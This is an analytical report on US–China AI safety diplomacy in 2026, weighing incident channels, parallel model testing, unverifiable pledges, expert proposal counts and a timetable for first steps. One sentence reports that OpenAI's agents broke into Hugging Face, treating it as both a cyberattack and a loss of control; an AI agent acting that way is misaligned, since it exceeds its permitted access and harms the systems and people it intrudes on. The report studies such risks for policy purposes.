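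MacCarthy and Schonander want specialists from both governments to meet regularly and describe how they find and reduce a short list of dangers, without negotiating. Neither side would adopt a safeguard only because the other had. Red lines and limits on releasing models might come later, once the two governments had rebuilt a minimum of trust. They also warn against using safety talks to limit Chinese capabilities, which is the job of export controls. If Washington pressed China to restrict its open-source models, it would be asking for something it does not require of American developers, and Beijing would suspect an attempt to hold Chinese companies back.

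Sheehan supports a similar approach, which he calls "AI safety in parallel". As a rough rule for what to share, he suggests that if a technique would make a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable, the United States should probably want even its adversaries to use it.

The main question is whether a weaker China would be more willing to accept limits. McGuire's own example, the Cuban missile crisis, only partly supports the idea that it would. The crisis frightened both superpowers, while a wider gap in AI would mostly frighten China. The Soviet Union was far behind in long-range missiles in 1962. It signed a test ban the next year but spent the rest of the decade building missiles. The two countries first limited the number of these missiles in 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. China might likewise respond to a larger American lead by spending more on its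 own chips and refusing limits until it had closed the gap.

McGuire also says that any agreement made now would be impossible to verify, but he expects better American models to make China fear detection later. He does not explain how a model would reveal a secret training run.

MacCarthy and Schonander's proposed exchange has the opposite weakness. It promises no result, so it could continue for years without anyone being able to say it had failed. The Institute for Peace & Diplomacy (2026) thinks AI is advancing too quickly for "the luxury of extended diplomatic process" and wants an early understanding of red lines. The institute seems right about the urgency, but there is little sign that the two governments could agree on red lines quickly.

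#### The Chinese objection

China is unlikely to accept McGuire's sequence willingly. He writes that Beijing would have "little leverage" in the eventual negotiations, and Cai Cuihong of Fudan University has said that China would not passively join frameworks that Washington defines alone. In May she also warned against using AI security as a reason to restrict cloud services, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Six months later the United States restricted Chinese companies' access to cloud computing power on national security grounds.

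Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technology, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). A Chinese official could cite McGuire as evidence, since he recommends combining safety talks with maximum pressure in one strategy.

The exchange that MacCarthy and Schonander propose fits Cai's conditions better, since both lists include testing methods and red teaming. But the two Americans rule out in advance any discussion of access to American models, and Chinese negotiators may ask why Washington gets to decide that.

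This disagreement matters less for the near-term steps than for larger agreements. An incident channel or a common format for test reports would not limit either country's AI, and McGuire accepts that a dialogue could build relationships for later negotiations. American hawks and doves could therefore support the same modest steps for different reasons, as long as neither group expects those steps to achieve what an agreement on limits would.

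### Promises that nobody can check

Most of the proposed statements would be declaratory commitments, meaning public pledges with no agreed way to check whether anyone keeps them. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, argues briefly in *AI Dialogue with China* against signing anything stronger, and offers two warnings from history.

R Street thinks an AI agreement would be vulnerable to both withdrawal and secret cheating, since a research programme that obeys a limit looks the same as one that breaks it. Its example of withdrawal is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships. When Japan withdrew in 1934, the other navies had spent years planning around limits that Japan no longer recognised. R Street considers the Soviet Union's secret cheating on the Biological Weapons Convention worse, because the countries that complied did not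 see it coming.

These arguments are good against an unverifiable cap on AI capabilities but much weaker against the near-term steps. R Street itself supports crisis lines and continued dialogue because they constrain nobody. The naval case is also a little less alarming than it sounds, because Japan gave the others two years' notice.

#### What the two countries' earlier pledges did

The United States and China have exchanged unverifiable promises before. In 1998 Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin agreed that their countries would not aim nuclear missiles at each other. The agreement was a gesture of goodwill, but it had almost no military effect because neither side could check the other's compliance and crews could restore the targets within minutes.

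In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking in order to help its own companies. Security firms then saw fewer Chinese break-ins at American companies, though the decline had begun before the deal and Washington had been threatening sanctions. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. The deal may have brought a couple of years of better behaviour, which is more than the missile agreement achieved. One difference is that companies could themselves detect some of the break-ins, so China risked being caught if it continued.

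In 1964 China promised never to use nuclear weapons first, its oldest pledge of this kind. American planners have never relied on it. But by most accounts China kept its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime for decades, which fits a force meant only for retaliation. A declaration can shape doctrine when a government turns it into orders, designs and training. It is then harder to abandon quickly, because officers have to change how they work.

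A pledge also gives officials a text to cite, as the 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons does, but neither government has published the broader understanding that Bessent reported from Shenzhen. According to The Straits Times, Bessent insists that the understanding has "nothing to do with competition". McGuire wrote in May that nuclear weapons were probably the only military capability for which the two countries would give up the advantages of AI. The November understanding would prove him wrong if it required either military to give something up, but so far nothing shows that it does.

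A pledge raises the penalty for an open breach, because other governments can cite the text against whoever broke it. But a secret breach has no consequences until someone exposes it, so a declaration does little to reassure a suspicious rival.

Some invented numbers show how little. Suppose American analysts think there is a 70 per cent chance that China intends to keep humans in control of nuclear launches. They assume that an honest China would certainly sign a pledge saying so, and that a dishonest one would sign nine times out of ten, since signing is free. After China signs, the chance that it is honest becomes

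0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 72 per cent.

The pledge has raised the analysts' estimate by two percentage points. Suppose instead that China does something a dishonest government would do only three times in ten, such as explaining in detail how its officers must check a computer's warning. Replacing 0.9 with 0.3 in the same calculation gives an estimate of 89 per cent. The analysts learn more from the second act because a dishonest government would find it harder to do.

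Sheehan argues that Americans should not take a Chinese official's word that his government tests for some danger, but that over several meetings they can usually tell whether he and his colleagues have thought seriously about it. The officials might still do nothing, so such meetings are better evidence of their competence than of their intentions.

#### Where cheating does least harm

The proposed steps differ a good deal in how much a cheat could gain from them.

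| Step | How a government could cheat | What the honest side would lose | Would it find out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notices | Stay silent, or blame an accident for a deliberate attack | Little from silence; possibly a lot from a false notice it believed | Often, if it can trace the intrusion |
| Parallel tests of an open-weight model | Report false scores or hide its best methods | Very little | False scores, yes, by repeating the test; hidden methods, no |
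| Acknowledging loss of control | Sign without meaning it | Almost nothing | No, but it hardly matters |
| Human control over nuclear use | Secretly automate retaliation | No weapon it wants, but the risk of accidental war would rise | Probably not |
| Human approval of each conventional attack | Let machines choose targets once fighting starts | Speed, at the worst time | Perhaps, but too late |

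Parallel tests are the least vulnerable to cheating, because each side can repeat them. Incident notices are nearly as secure, since sending them is worthwhile even if the other side sends none. A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear use would be the hardest to check, but if one country broke it, the other would not want to do the same. The promise about conventional attacks is the most vulnerable, since an army that kept it could lose battles to one that did not.

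Outsiders can also check some promises about civilian models. If Beijing promised that its leading developers would test for dangerous abilities, anyone could count the published results. Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported any safety test results alongside a release in the past year, according to the Korea Times. American testers can also examine released Chinese models directly. One such evaluation found that Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models did, according to MacCarthy and Schonander.

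Chinese testers can send questions to the American models available to them, but they can't inspect the weights of closed ones. China's promises about its models are therefore easier to check than America's, at least after release. Chinese officials could reasonably ask for something in return, such as fuller published test reports from American companies.

### Politics in Washington

The Republicans' losses in the November midterm elections could make Trump more or less cooperative with China. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times that a deal on farm exports would help the president after those losses, particularly in agricultural states. That gives Trump a reason to keep relations calm. But the new Congress meets in January, and although an executive arrangement does not need its approval, its members can question officials about the talks or refuse to fund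 the testing centre.

Tougher chip controls have support in both parties. The House has passed a Republican's bill on remote access to chips, and senators are considering proposals to review chip licences and track exported chips, according to ETV Bharat. House Democrats have asked for records on Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, EconoTimes reports. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. Analysts had expected the affair not to block the AI talks, according to an AFP article in The Straits Times, and Bessent says it did not come up when Trump met Xi.

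Administration officials have also disagreed publicly. Bessent said that Lutnick's department had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. When the department issued its new chip rule, it said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, according to The Vanguard USA. If so, Bessent's department was behind the rule while he was leading the AI talks. This may help him in Congress by making it harder to call him soft on China. But Chinese officials cannot dismiss the rule as the work of hardliners in another department, and they may wonder whether he will use what he learns in the talks to write the next one.

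Bessent later played down the quarrel. The talks still depend heavily on him, and the testing centre whose experts he needs has lost two directors since April. Trump seems comfortable with personal diplomacy and told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that frequent summits become valuable when they build institutions strong enough that presidents do not have to settle every dispute. By that standard, it would help if the next American and Chinese officials in these jobs inherited written procedures and named contacts.

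## Which steps have the most support, and in what order could they come?

Washington and Beijing will have to choose among the proposals, because they cannot write procedures for all of them at once and the officials who would write them are also negotiating tariffs. Twelve lists of proposals from 2026 give a rough idea of which ones experts in both countries would choose.

### Twelve lists, counted

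Eight of the lists are American. Two are linked to the Brookings Institution: its July article, and three steps proposed by its China expert Kyle Chan, which MacCarthy and Schonander quote. Two more are from IAPS, one by Karson and Koh and one by Godek and Elmgren. The others are Singer's commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, the Asia Society analysis, Paul Triolo's idea for a crisis mechanism, and *Ahead of Beijing*, an essay by Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026), three Americans who went to China around the end of April. They concluded that there was a basis for structured talks on loss of control.

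Three of the lists are by Chinese scholars. Those by Xiao Qian and Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University are in the collection by Xiao and colleagues. The list by Cai Cuihong of Fudan University is in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, which also includes further points from Xiao and Sun. The twelfth list is the joint statement on biosecurity by NTI, an American organization, and CACDA, a Chinese one.

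In the table, "yes" means the paper proposes the step. "Partly" means it proposes a weaker version or only suggests discussing the subject. Some of these ratings are judgement calls, and another reader might rate a few steps differently.

| List | Incident channel | Exchange on testing | Shared terms | Human control of weapons | Loss of control | AI and biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings | Partly | Yes | Partly | – | Partly | Partly |
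| Chan | Yes | Partly | – | – | – | – |
| Singer | – | Yes | Partly | – | – | – |
| Karson and Koh | Yes | – | Yes | – | Partly | – |
| Godek and Elmgren | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| Asia Society | – | Yes | Partly | – | Partly | Yes |
| Triolo | Yes | – | – | Partly | – | Partly |
| Kelly and colleagues | – | – | – | – | Yes | – |
| Xiao | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | – | Partly |
| Sun | – | – | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
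| Cai | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Partly | – |
| NTI and CACDA | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| **Yes (of 12 lists)** | 6 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| **Partly** | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| **Yes (of 7 linked groups)** | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The incident channel has the most support, closely followed by the exchange on testing. Two less demanding ideas have support from one source each. Xiao wants joint or parallel exercises in which both sides work through a hypothetical AI emergency, and Godek and Elmgren want a review after each real emergency.

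The last row counts related lists as one group because several of the lists are not independent. Karson Elmgren co-wrote three of them. Xiao and Sun work at the same centre, Chan's employer published the July article, and Triolo is an honorary fellow of the Asia Society centre whose analysis draws on his work. This leaves seven groups. The channel and the testing exchange then tie at five, while support for shared terms falls from four to two. Even the seven groups know each other fairly well, because Tsinghua and Brookings have held unofficial talks on AI since 2019.

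There are also too few Chinese texts to say much about Chinese opinion. All three scholars work at universities that favour dialogue, and none speaks for the government. Cai's list comes from an English summary, so it may leave out points that matter more to a Chinese reader. Nobody from the PLA, the security ministries or the commerce ministry is included, although the commerce ministry helps to run the talks.

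Only Chinese scholars fully endorse further work on human control of weapons. The American authors were mostly writing about civilian models, after Anthropic's Mythos had alarmed both governments. They may think the 2024 nuclear statement settled the matter, whereas Sun treats it as the foundation for further steps.

A step with a low count may still be valuable, because most authors left out whatever they thought impossible. Xiao calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic". Karson and Koh chose the channel partly because it was relatively achievable, and the Asia Society piece is closer to a forecast than a wish list. Some lists also cover only one subject, so Karson and Koh's omission of testing is not evidence against it.

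The experts were also following the diplomacy closely. Godek and Elmgren, for example, published their design in a month when officials were due to meet on AI. If experts propose what officials already seem to be considering, and officials then announce it, the match is weak evidence of who persuaded whom.

### Chinese conditions on scope and reciprocity

Cai gives the fullest account of the terms on which China might cooperate. She sees a paradox in which both countries seek security through a technological lead but may end up less secure. *China-US launch AI dialogue* summarises her remedy as three principles.

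In the first step, each side would tell the other about incidents, testing methods and red-teaming, as well as ways to detect deepfakes and trace where digital content came from. Cai asks that information flow both ways and that Washington not write the definitions alone. She does not ask for a concession in return for each safeguard, so this step is compatible with Sheehan's "parallel" approach.

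Her second principle is to limit cooperation to dangers such as cyberattacks, AI-enabled fraud, loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure, and AI in nuclear command. She does not want AI security to become an excuse for restricting open-source models, scientific exchange, or the movement of researchers. Brookings agrees with her about open-source models.

Xiao also wants narrow subjects, but Sun's list is much longer. It includes unemployment, climate forecasting, education, and AI's effect on people's sense of their own worth. These may be good subjects for scholars, but a government dialogue led by the same officials as the tariff negotiations would probably get through very few of them.

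Fraud might be a useful early subject, although fraud and deepfakes hardly appear in the American lists. Criminals use cloned voices to rob people in both countries, and sharing a method for detecting fake voices does little to make a rival's model more capable. Political disinformation, which has its own essay in the Tsinghua collection, would be much harder because each government would accuse the other of spreading it.

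Cai's third principle is openness. She wants to include developing countries rather than let a few technological powers form a closed club. Researchers at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an old and well-connected think tank, emphasize leadership instead. They argue that only China and the United States have the capacity and convening power to lead other countries to an effective system. Both views would allow the two countries to go first, but Cai's would make it harder for them to keep their definitions private.

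### Overlap in the two countries' own documents

In 2025 researchers at Harvard, George Washington University and elsewhere looked for common ground in policy and company documents instead of asking experts what they wanted. They read more than 40 documents from the two countries in the original languages and sorted the contents with categories adapted from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies. They then compared the two countries on which risks the documents' writers worried about and how those writers proposed to govern AI.

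Researchers found strong or moderate overlap between US and Chinese writing on AI in several areas. Writers in both countries worried about unreliable systems and about algorithms that outsiders cannot understand. They also agreed that many groups should take part in governing AI and that AI could itself improve safety.

An advantage of this method is that the documents were written for domestic reasons, not to please a foreign negotiator. But similar words can reflect different aims. A Chinese regulator may want "transparency" so that the state can examine an algorithm, while an American company may mean a document for its customers. Two governments can also worry about the same risk but prefer to deal with it separately. The study predates the American order of June 2026 and the latest Chinese framework, so it probably understates the current overlap on the more extreme risks.

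The finding on reliability is the most useful for choosing a first step. Brookings includes hallucinations and defective code in its short list of risks, and Sun also names hallucinations. Bucknall and colleagues suggested beginning with subjects of this kind. Testers could practise working together on unreliable models before moving on to hacking or biological weapons, though few people would rank unreliability as the greatest danger.

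### What the governments have taken up

The governments have formally announced two of the experts' ideas, the dialogue itself and the incident channel. UDN says the channel is for "major" sudden incidents, and Bessent has spoken of "serious" ones, which is a small sign that neither side wants a message about every malfunction. UDN also reported that the two teams met several times, online and in person, to prepare the agenda and participant list for a session on 27 November. Neither government is known to have published an outcome.

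Bessent's statements are the main evidence for three other steps: the exchange on testing, the protocol on non-state actors and the understanding on military decisions. According to UDN, he said the military understanding came with other safeguards, which he did not specify.

Trump sounded much less keen on sharing in September. Before the May summit, China's ambassador had suggested that the two countries should "check brakes before setting off". After the September summit, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and that he was "not looking to open it up" to China while the United States was ahead, CBS News reports. Bessent announced his expectations for the testing exchange about six weeks later. Either Trump had softened by then, or he does not regard testing methods as part of what he wants to protect, and an American official would want to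 know which before handing over a test format.

The governments' published text on AI omits much of what the experts propose, including a shared definition of an incident, a joint statement on loss of control or biological weapons, and a reaffirmation of the nuclear principle.

Military talks have moved further than the AI lists suggest. CBS News reports that in September the two sides agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. A working group on the subject held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The maritime talks followed in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, where officers settled their topics for 2027. None of these meetings is known to have dealt with AI, but officers could use such meetings to discuss the understanding that Bessent announced.

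### How the steps compare

The ratings below are judgements based on the designs and objections described above. "Cost of cheating" means what a government that kept an agreement would lose if the other broke it.

| Step | What it would achieve | New legal powers? | Counterparts? | Cost of cheating | Exposure to a quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notices | A lot in a crisis, little otherwise | Not to send them; the US needs some to learn of incidents reliably | Possible pairs, none named | Low for silence, high for a false notice that it believes | High |
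| Shared list of incident types | Faster and less ambiguous notices | No | Yes, among experts | Almost none | Low |
| Joint review after an incident | Fewer repeats, some trust | Only to compel companies | Partly | Low | High after a serious incident |
| Common test format and parallel tests | Better knowledge of what models can do | No | Yes, though the Chinese testers cannot negotiate | Very low | Moderate |
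| Common danger thresholds | A lot, if someone acts on them | Yes in the US, to bind developers | No | Moderate | High |
| Reaffirming human control of nuclear use | Little at first | No | Yes, the presidents | Low | Low |
| Human checks on nuclear warnings | A lot | No, military orders would do | Not in the AI dialogue | Warning time lost for less safety | High |
| Human approval of attacks by AI systems | A lot, if defined strictly | No, military orders would do | Not in the AI dialogue | High in a war | High |
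| Acknowledging loss of control | Some, mainly in Washington | No | Yes | Almost none | Moderate |
| Stating that the ban on biological weapons covers digital designs | A little legal clarity | No | Yes, the diplomats | Low; the ban already exists | Moderate |

The steps that would achieve the most generally need military orders, new American law, or trust that does not exist. The main exception is incident notices, which could matter a great deal and can start without new powers. That is probably why so many experts propose them.

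The nuclear reaffirmation is one of the easiest steps in the table, yet neither government has taken it and few experts call for it.

The column on exposure to quarrels is the least certain. Karson and Koh expect military contacts to suffer first, but the Shanghai talks went ahead the same week Washington's new chip rule took effect. That is only one case, and the dispute was not over Taiwan, but it suggests that a channel run through trade negotiators may now be at greater risk than one run by military officers.

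Finding counterparts is also getting harder on the American side. Some of CAISSI's senior officials were due to work for the National Cyber Director, but Trump has since replaced him after a series of outages, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026).

### An order based on what depends on what

Some steps cannot work until others are in place. For incidents, the order is fairly clear:

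1. **Name the contacts.** Each government names an office and a technical expert, and they exchange a test message.
2. **Agree on examples.** The contacts write a page of events that call for a notice and events that do not. A full definition can wait.
3. **Send notices.** Either side can now send one that the other will recognise and pass to the right person.
4. **Review them together.** This has to follow a real incident, and it should lead the two sides to correct the page of examples.

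Either side could send a notice now without the first two steps, and should in an emergency, but the notice would take longer to reach someone who understood it.

Work on testing can proceed alongside the other steps. The two countries' testers first need to agree on a common format, then test the same model in parallel, and only then set a common threshold, because a threshold is useful only if both sides get similar results from the same model. For example, if Washington and Beijing agreed that a model scoring above 40 per cent on a hacking test was dangerous, but American testers got a score of 35 per cent from a model and Chinese testers got 55, the model would pass in the United States and fail in China.

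Joint statements need less preparation than the other steps. At any meeting, the presidents could reaffirm that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, or acknowledge the risk of losing control of AI. A rule on nuclear warnings would have to come later, because the two militaries would first need to agree on what a human must be able to check. Promises about how developers contain their AI agents should also wait until each government can find out whether its own developers are containing them as promised.

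### The orders that experts propose

Godek and Elmgren's four functions are, in order, definitions, routine exchanges, notification and joint review. This is nearly the same order, except that naming the contacts should come first, because somebody has to write the definitions. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, similarly want the two governments to make a habit of talking before an emergency.

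Singer and Brookings would begin with testing, while Karson and Koh would begin with the channel. Neither step depends on the other, so the governments could start both. The practical limit is staff, because both steps would need CAISSI's few engineers. If the governments have to choose, the channel should come first, because an incident can happen at any time, both presidents have already agreed to a channel, and Trump's remark about not opening up makes the testing exchange less certain.

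Triolo would define red lines at the start, while Brookings would leave them for later. Brookings's order is better because notices can begin without red lines. Triolo's might deter more, but the channel would have to wait until the two countries agreed on red lines, the hardest negotiation on the list.

The Asia Society expects a layered arrangement to emerge over one to two years or more, covering cyberattacks and biological misuse first and loss of control only in the most optimistic case. The incidents of 2026 make that division a little artificial. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was both a cyberattack and a loss of control, and any useful page of examples would have to include it. Officials may therefore end up discussing loss of control as early as step two, even if they don't put it on the agenda.

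In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a commentary for the Chinese outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri (2026) proposes that the US–China dialogue next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The subject is sensible, and China already requires checks before release. But a joint commitment should come near the end of the sequence, because the two sides would need comparable tests and the US government would need a law before it could promise anything binding on American companies.

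Starting with small steps also has some precedent. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* points out that rules for aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance grew out of narrow, practical arrangements. But those fields had decades to develop, while AI models may change a good deal within one presidential term.

### Miami, the trade truce and after

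The next fixed dates are the G20 meeting in Miami in mid-December and the expiry of the trade truce on 10 January, less than four weeks later.

Beijing does not seem to want a conflict before then. On 24 November it extended its pause on export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals needed for chips and military equipment, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. The same report says Xi wants calm relations with Washington before a Communist Party congress in 2027. That calm is conditional, however, as a researcher at China's commerce ministry told the paper that Beijing had "many options" if American restrictions did more damage.

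| Time | Realistic step | Reason for the timing |
|---|---|---|
| G20, mid-December 2026 | The presidents reaffirm the nuclear principle and each names an office for the channel | Both are short, and Trump will want something to announce |
| Before 10 January 2027 | The two offices exchange a first test message | A failed trade truce could stop the negotiators from meeting |
| February to June 2027 | A page of examples, then the first notices; a common test format | Trump's AI task force is due to report in February |
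| Second half of 2027 | A parallel test; a joint paper on biological designs | The Biological Weapons Convention's review conference is due by the end of the year |
| 2028 | Joint reviews, and perhaps first talks on thresholds | They need a record of notices and tests, and an American election follows in November |

The December timetable is optimistic. Unless officials settled the matter on 27 November, they would have a couple of weeks to choose offices that they did not choose in the previous two months. If they have not chosen them by the Miami meeting, the presidents could still announce a date for naming them, which they did not do in September.

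The order of the first two rows matters more than the exact dates. If the truce collapsed, it would affect He Lifeng and Bessent, who are now responsible for the channel. If the State Department and China's foreign ministry had already begun exchanging test messages, those exchanges could continue without a meeting of the trade teams. Beijing might still order its diplomats to stop answering, as it has done with other communication lines.

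If the truce lapses before either side names a contact, the channel will probably have to wait until they restore the truce. Parallel testing might be less affected, because the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAISSI could start comparing results before their governments were ready to meet again.
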